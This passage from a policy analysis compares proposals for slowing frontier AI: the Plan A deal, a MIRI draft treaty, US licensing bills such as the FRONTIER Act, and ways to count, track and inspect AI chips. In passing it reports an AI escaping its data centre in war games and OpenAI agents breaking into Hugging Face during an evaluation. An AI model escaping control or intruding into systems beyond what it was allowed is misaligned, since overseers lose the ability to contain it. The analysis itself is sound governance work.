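| Do officials understand it as needed? | They must see a deal with China as the answer | They must see superintelligence itself as the danger | They must see uncontrolled AI as a reason for bans at home |
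| Does the state restrain AI or race? | Both powers slow down; the US keeps its lead in chips | Both halt; the US gives up its lead | Countries restrain themselves before institutions exist to hold rivals back |
| Does it act in time? | Deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive | In stages, from a text ready in advance | Immediately, to gain 20 years |
| Can it enforce its decision? | Each state regulates its own companies in view of the others | States track chips, with sanctions and disruption as a last resort | Independent national regulators issue licences |

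None of the plans explains how governments become willing in as much detail as it explains what they should do afterwards.

### Would the same political will support a shutdown?

Plan A requires a great deal from governments. To make progress reversible, it proposes that each power be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. It suggests that America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, or that each side hold a remote off switch for the other's chips. Some readers object that leaders with enough political will for this would also have enough to shut down frontier AI development, or even to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. Plan A calls a full shutdown "Plan S".

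Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games of its own, and they give the objection some support. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. In a sizeable minority, the players representing governments let the race continue until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and then agreed to shut everything down, usually too late. In three or four games they also planned to rebuild AI slowly and openly, much as in Plan A, but only after the shutdown. Players can only guess how real leaders would behave, and the organisers chose the starting point. Still, the games give no evidence that a managed slowdown is easier to agree on than a halt.

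A shutdown is also simpler to begin. Kokotajlo says inspectors could, without any new technology, visit the data centres today and check that the chips were cold and switched off.

Plan A argues that a shutdown would be harder to maintain. It says even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. It also raises the risk of covert projects, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might matter little while public projects stayed ahead of it, but a great deal if everyone else had stopped. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that it was more feasible and more stable. In comments on the plan's release, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

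A deal signed in 2029 would need political support that lasted through at least the American elections of 2032 and 2036. Under Plan A, voters' incomes would grow rapidly in the meantime, whereas under a shutdown they would forgo those gains. About ten of the war games began with an agreement in principle. In roughly two of these, the players restricted computing power so crudely that safety research made little progress, and a new American administration then lifted the restrictions.

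But the scenario's historical example, the START treaties, doesn't show that a shutdown would fail quickly. The treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after thirty years. That would be long enough for Plan A's slowdown and for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* hopes to gain.

Plan A would also make a breakdown more dangerous in one respect, because the world would keep building data centres that could be used in a new race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, another of its authors, accepts that this construction is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable and the arrangements for destroying the chips would work.

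Dismantling the chip industry would depend least on lasting political will, since advanced factories take years to rebuild, but it would be the hardest to agree on. The factories that make the best AI chips also make processors for phones. Political will in the United States and China would not be enough, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to sacrifice some of their most valuable companies.

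The objection is therefore strongest for the first few months. Plan A begins with a halt to training, so a government able to start Plan A could also start a shutdown. Whether the government should resume training depends on how long the agreement is likely to last and whether more capable AI would help with safety research. The authors say they are uncertain.

### Could any leader strike the deal?

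Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Plan A is the most exposed to this criticism because it specifies when the transformation happens. It depends on candidates competing in 2028 to offer dramatic AI policies, and on the winner choosing the right one.

Two years before the election, the signs were mixed. Democrats who might run in 2028 were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The progressive pollster Adam Carlson called the party "overly cautious" and wondered whether Vice President JD Vance might become the first major candidate to support a moratorium on data centres. Candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections had been quicker to take up such ideas, which is some evidence that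 electoral competition can move politicians as the scenario expects. But a candidate can oppose a data centre without having a view on superintelligence, and stopping construction at home doesn't require a deal with China.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most politicians regard AI and China as separate subjects, and that a candidate who wanted to look tough on unpopular AI companies would do better to promise a government takeover. Nationalization would face serious obstacles in court, but it makes a simpler slogan than joint research transparency with Beijing. So a leader could come under intense pressure to act on AI without ever considering a treaty.

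Even two willing leaders would have trouble agreeing on terms. One critic Mowshowitz discusses believes that China might accept equality with America in AI, but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another says that America will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, China could reject Plan A because it gives the United States a chip advantage, and the United States could reject the MIRI draft because it gives up the American lead. Mowshowitz concedes that a bargain would be difficult, but replies that agreements often look impossible until leaders have a strong enough reason to make them.

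His view has some historical support. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Few people would have predicted that in 1983, so a leader's past hostility is a poor guide to what he might sign. But the treaty required less sacrifice than an AI deal would. Both countries kept thousands of other warheads, and no major part of the American economy depended on the missiles they gave up.

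Kokotajlo prefers the example of the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as if they were fighting a war together. The comparison shows how quickly relations can change, but the Soviet Union had a German army on its territory when it accepted American help. An AI that had not yet done anything comparable would give the United States and China much less reason to cooperate.

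Kokotajlo also cites how quickly the Trump administration went from rejecting AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model. This is good evidence that a government can change its policy quickly, but weaker evidence that it would accept limits on itself, because the order restricted one company and required no concession to China.

A crisis might make a deal more plausible but these particular deals less plausible. *The scramble* predicts that the first phase of managing superintelligence will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and a group of about fifteen people made the key decisions over thirteen days with incomplete information. A president in that position would not have to persuade the whole political class first, but he would have no time to negotiate research transparency or the location of data centres. The 1962 bargain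 was short enough to settle in a few messages. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, the United States promised not to invade, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The closest equivalent for AI would be an order to stop training, with the terms for restarting left until later.

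## What would a licensing regime require of lawmakers and regulators?

Licensing requires less international agreement than a global compute limit, because one legislature can impose it on every company that wants to sell in its market. But it requires more of that country's officials. Under ordinary product law, a company can sell a product until someone shows that it has broken a rule, whereas a licensing law keeps the product off the market until an official approves it. The official therefore needs enough knowledge to judge the product and enough backing to refuse it.

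A full regime for frontier AI would work in seven steps:

1. Lawmakers decide which developers need a licence. Most proposals use training compute, sometimes combined with a company's revenue or spending.
2. The developer applies. It sets out what it plans to train or release, what could go wrong and how it would prevent that.
3. The regulator tests the model, or has a trusted laboratory do so. Testers look for abilities such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and for attempts to escape the operators' control.
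4. Officials compare the results with a safety standard and then grant the licence, refuse it or ask for changes.
5. They attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the model or rules for guarding its weights, the numerical settings that training produces.
6. They keep watching after release, through inspections and compulsory incident reports, because users discover abilities that testers missed.
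7. They suspend or revoke the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or the model proves more dangerous than expected. Customers may depend on the model by then, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Several proposals that people describe as licensing leave out the power to refuse. They may still be worth having, but they are not licences.

### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

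The academic paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and some way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for enforcement, and a supervisor with powers to punish was another. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further and proposed a framework that would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body.

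The two senators' next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was milder because it would require developers to take a test but not to pass it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model.

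In 2026 two proposals returned to full licensing. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published one in October. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) calls it a framework rather than an introduced bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter and have to renew it every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority funded by charter fees would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

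The comparison with banks is only partly apt, because a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, now decides on national bank charters. American state legislatures used to charter banks one at a time, and the resulting favouritism and bribery helped persuade many states to adopt general rules instead. A vote in Congress on each large AI company could bring those problems back. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", although it would forbid such companies to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. An official could not apply that rule to a firm like Amazon, which has both, without knowing which of its businesses needed the charter.

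The other full licensing scheme is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would ban superintelligence. For less powerful advanced models, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute them and a separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A new cabinet-level department could order a model offline, and some reckless violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

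The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that advanced development would pause until the regulator was running and had rules and a review process. Under most schemes, if the government is slow to hire, companies carry on and the public bears the risk. Under this one the companies would have to wait, which would give them a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but also to press it for quick approvals.

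The definition of superintelligence would need a lot of work. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the abilities to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission among the bill's criteria. OpenAI's agents showed the second ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so officials might immediately have to decide whether the permanent ban covered models already in use.

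| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Get a licence from an independent body | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Submit the model for government testing | No, compulsory testing |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Register, publish safety plans and pay for outside checks | No, disclosure and audits with an emergency stop |
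| National AI Charter Act (2026) | Get a company charter, and approval for each high-risk system | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Get permission to develop and approval to deploy | Yes, with a ban on superintelligence |

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the best-developed regulatory machinery is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan in July, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The only licences it contains are for auditors.

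The duties depend on how much computing power a company uses to train a model, its AI spending and its revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours, and publish a report on each new model. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register. Companies with $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion would need continuing checks by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department had licensed.

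Registration is a little like a licence, because a large developer could not operate without it. But to register, a developer provides names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not have to pass a safety test. The specific penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that has spent at least $1 billion.

An IVO would report at least every six months on whether a company's precautions were good enough. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or meant to do about any recommendations. The penalties in the section on IVOs mostly concern missing reports, refused access and false statements, though later regulations could require companies to correct faults in their precautions. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to put a value on future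 benefits and on disasters that had never happened, and a very useful model could pass despite a substantial risk of catastrophe.

The government's strongest power is the emergency order. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding to renew it. Keeping a dangerous model suspended for a year would take one provisional order and four final ones. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In licensing, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the applicant,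 because uncertainty counts against them.

The IVO checks might not start until about 18 months after the law passed, because the rules for licensing IVOs would take up to 180 days and the checks would become compulsory up to a year after the first IVO got its licence. The scheme would also weaken over time, because officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to consider improvements in algorithms when they reviewed it. If training becomes more efficient as fast as Barnett's estimates suggest, a model as able as today's 10²⁶ models could fall below the threshold within a year, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

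### A statute, an agency and a refusal

Licensing on this scale cannot start with an executive order alone, so lawmakers must first show the political will to vote for it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 31 Republican representatives.

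The National Law Review (2026) points out that Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and charters, and it expects bipartisan bills, including the FRONTIER Act, to have a better chance of passing. It cites an October survey in which 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. That is strong support for some kind of action, but "more regulation" could mean incident reporting or a power to shut down a company's main product.

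The second test of political will is funding. The obvious body to test models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. Obernolte's separate bill would give it a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he told a House hearing in July that it would need closer to $100 million, but he had withdrawn his own amendment for that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling set by another committee. If officials' readiness to commit money is a sign of political will, as Brinkerhoff argued, then will was limited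 even among members who wanted a stronger agency, since the bill would provide only about a fifth of what Obernolte said it needed.

The third test comes when a regulator refuses an application. The best-known American example is Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who received the application for the sedative thalidomide in 1960. By law the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, while the company complained to her superiors. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it. Kelsey was able to hold thalidomide back at first, without proof that it harmed babies, because the law let her object and her superiors supported her.

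The American government had no comparable AI law in 2026, but it made decisions that resembled licensing. It used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the decision to block Anthropic's models to a contest for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on that decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

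Restoring access may have been the right decision, but outsiders have seen too little of the evidence to judge. Still, the episode shows that the will to block a model can appear and weaken quickly. A licensing statute would help by specifying who decides and on what grounds, but it would not protect an official whom the president could dismiss. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

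### Voluntary testing under the June order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up the nearest thing to a national testing system. In the first stage, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials use these tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together.

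A company can decline at every stage. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order must not be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Companies may still feel obliged to take part, because the government buys their products and controls their exports. Officials have also made the system hard to assess. They said on 3 August that they had finished the detailed framework, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) found that they had not disclosed the tests or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they still had not released the framework more than a month later.

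Voluntary testing produced some capacity before the order. By May, all five leading American developers had agreed to give CAISI early access, and CAISI had finished more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A future licensor could use that experience. But testing shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own evaluation.

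### The agencies that would do the work

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Either sum is small for an office that would have to understand models costing many times as much. Two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that by November CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to a White House office. Some people in the debate hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

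It has good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Keeping them is harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but many examiners would expect to look for their next job among the companies they examined.

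The UK AI Security Institute has much more funding than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's larger total, so the two figures imply a budget between $80 million and $90 million. Developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence that money and staff improve testing, though companies choose what to put in those documents. The institute cannot order a company to fix anything or keep a model off the market. Its influence depends on access that companies grant and on its links with the rest of the British government.

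The European Union has more law in place. Its AI Act doesn't require approval before release, so it is not a licensing regime for general-purpose models. Developers have to document these models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. These powers come close to the last two steps of a licensing regime, but the Commission has to find a problem before it can act on it, usually when Europeans are already using the model.

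Supporters of licensing want AI to be regulated more like older industries. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, said in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have had to meet public terms for generations. The FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each employ thousands of people, and each can stop a product or plant before it reaches the public. These agencies also know roughly what to look for, because drug makers have to run clinical trials against measures the FDA accepts, and engineers have studied the physics of reactors for decades. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act, even on a task as simple as booking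 a flight.

The comparison is also harder because drug trials and reactor reviews take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. If reviewing a model took as long as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes to review a reactor design, the developer would have replaced the model before the review ended. A licensor could save time by testing less, or could examine the company's general precautions instead of each model, as the FRONTIER Act does.

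Lawmakers would also have to decide where to put the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought promoting the industry had compromised the commission's regulation of it. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose purpose is economic growth, and some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it for similar reasons.

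### The 737 MAX and dependence on the applicant

A large agency can still come to rely on the companies it licenses. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to certify much of the design on its behalf. Boeing supervised and paid the employees who did this work on its aircraft.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had given deceptive accounts of MCAS to the FAA staff responsible for training requirements. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing prepared a fix, and grounded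 them only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing because Boeing knew its own aircraft best and delegation saved the agency time. Each delegated task gave FAA engineers less practice at finding faults themselves, so the agency could lose skill without anyone there being corrupt. An AI licensor would start in a weaker position than the FAA because it would have a fraction of the staff and would need developers to explain models that even the developers do not fully understand.

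The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, because they could not be part of the company they checked. They would have a legal right of access to records and staff, whereas AI companies can now limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell below the standard, unless the IVO had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would still hire the IVO, so a strict one might lose its client to a more lenient rival, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Under the bill, congressional investigators would report on the IVOs' independence every year, which would at least reveal this problem if it arose.

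### Starting small

The case for starting with a modest scheme is that people learn to regulate by doing it. Officials would learn who the developers were from registration and what goes wrong from incident reports, and by repeating tests they would develop methods that a court might accept. When alarm later made a stronger law possible, trained staff would already be in place. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy tends to move in short bursts between long quiet periods. If so, work in the quiet periods determines what a government can do in the next burst. The FDA developed roughly this way, enforcing rules on labels and impure drugs after 1906 and reviewing safety before sale from 1938, until a 1962 law required it to approve each new drug before sale. That took 56 years, though, and the laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed drug disasters.

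Opponents of a weak licensor fear that customers and politicians would trust its approval more than its work justified, and that a company could answer every complaint by pointing to its certificate. Conservatives add that politicians could use licensing as a weapon. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column against the Sanders–Casar bill, warns that a cabinet department could favour some companies over others. The treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives that fear some basis, although it happened without a licensing law, and clear statutory grounds for refusing a licence might have made such treatment harder.

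Much depends on whether the weak scheme replaces other protections or adds to them, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace some. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. It would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. It would also make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the new office proved timid or understaffed, other officials would have less room to act in its place. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to override only state laws less strict than the bill, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

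## What would it take to enforce a global compute limit?

Governments that agree to limit computing power must count the AI chips, locate them, check what they run, look for undeclared sites, and punish violations, in that order. An early failure undermines the later steps, since inspectors can't check a chip they haven't found. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are a better target than data or algorithms because frontier training needs so many of them and the sites that hold them are large enough to observe. It also reports that the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so the job keeps growing while officials prepare for it.

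### What the limits would cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits both training runs and clusters of chips. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP, and bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Developers have published the weights of many powerful older models, so governments can't stop people from using these models, but they can try to stop major improvements to them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

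The largest cluster that could stay outside these facilities has 16 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work, the cluster performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, assuming that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and spend 50 per cent of their capacity on useful work.

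| Limit in the draft | Effect | Time to reach it at 40% use | Time with 8-bit numbers and 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval for a run | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans further training of an older model | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans a new training run | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit slows secret training of a banned new model, but it protects much less against someone who downloads an old model and improves it. The owner of a legal cluster could break the 10²³ limit within months, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

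A lower cluster limit would narrow this gap but leave far more sites to check. A million chips could fill 10 sites of 100,000 chips, 1,000 sites of 1,000, or 62,500 sites of 16. Inspecting all 62,500 once a year would take 250 visits every working day. Cutting the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would double the maximum number of sites. Small sites are also harder to find. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but it is unclear how easy those with 1,000 would be, and finding those with fewer than 100 is likely to be very difficult.

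Plan A has no comparable fixed ceiling on training runs. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and new AI chips could go only to data centres that both powers audit. The two governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. Total computing power would keep growing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Plan A's inspectors would therefore have to make large training runs visible and keep them within the agreed ceiling, rather than prevent them as the MIRI draft requires.

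### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or an annual fall of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. The rate remains uncertain, and Barnett's more recent range is 3 to 60 times.

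At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years to give the same protection. At the 60-fold rate, it would fall below one chip in about eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. Another such discovery could make the thresholds obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

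The draft would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China supported it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, and propose checking compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

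Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. If that is roughly right, a hidden group with 16 chips could not use most of the new methods. Another participant thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case policing data centres would not be enough. Neither claim has strong evidence, but the choice of threshold depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

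### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the factories are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

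For existing chips, each government would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had arranged certification of their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report a chip as broken and keep using it.

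*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to confirm a chip's location. One is physical inspection, which could start immediately if inspectors had access. The other is a mechanism on the chip that reports its location remotely. In one common design, the chip answers a coded query from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

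Scher and colleagues regard remote systems as immature and warn that owners could refuse to update a chip's built-in software. At first, governments would therefore depend on sales records, electricity data, interviews with data-centre technicians and site visits. Intelligence services could probably track sites with as few as 10,000 chips, and large sites might take only days or weeks to locate. Moving scattered chips would take longer, because it might require building space for them.

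### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors in a declared facility have to know whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would make developers show the technical body all their training code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Companies in each country would have to let the other country's officials supervise some of their most valuable work.

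Automated checks could reduce the need for trust. For example, a data centre could keep a log of its work while a secure machine repeated random pieces and compared the results. If someone had disguised illegal training as 5 per cent of the logged work, the probability that 60 random checks would all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent. But inspectors would still need to know that the log was complete and no chip had done unlogged work.

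*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking compliance with data-centre rules appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, with 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the price of each new data centre.

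Scher and colleagues expect secure controls on the chips themselves to take longer. They cite two to five years of development, then one to two years to retrofit old chips or perhaps four years to produce new ones. The total is three to nine years. The cost is small by the standards of the AI industry, but a government that waited for a crisis before funding the work would have to rely on resident inspectors or switched-off chips until the controls were ready.

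### Looking for hidden sites

Neither plan assumes that governments will find every chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes that they will locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a rival will hide the rest. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says, in a reply to critics, that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous.

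The MIRI draft would not work with a leak that large. In Plan A's scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 per cent of that is 3 million. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 3 million chips could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 minutes. Plan A can work despite a hidden stock of chips only because its public projects are supposed to stay far ahead, and a halt would prevent that.

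Both plans therefore need intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, without relying on other governments' cooperation. The MIRI draft adds protection for whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, a method borrowed from the treaty banning chemical weapons. But under its third article, an Executive Council approves these inspections, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. On its face, this would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory.

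### Punishing a violation

Under the draft, punishment would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's project by other means. Plan A relies on a more specific threat. Each power could destroy the other's data centres or switch off its chips, which would run only while the rival kept sending them encrypted permission.

Forethought, a research group that supports the basic idea of slowing down, doubts in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this threat would work. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Inspectors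 who needed three days to confirm a violation might be too late.

The victim might also decide not to retaliate. If the United States cheated and China retaliated as planned, both would lose their main data centres. Both would still have chips in storage, but the United States would have far more. Forethought calculates that retaliation would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly. The threat of counter-retaliation would therefore protect the cheat, whereas in nuclear deterrence the threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack.

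Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. Governments would no longer need the political will to order a strike, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions how much the speed of an intelligence explosion matters, and puts more weight on what researchers know about making AI safe when it begins. A critic objects that the AI Futures Project's plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying compute. Most disputes would probably be about a late report or a broken sensor, and bombing would be far too severe a penalty for either.

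### What American export controls show

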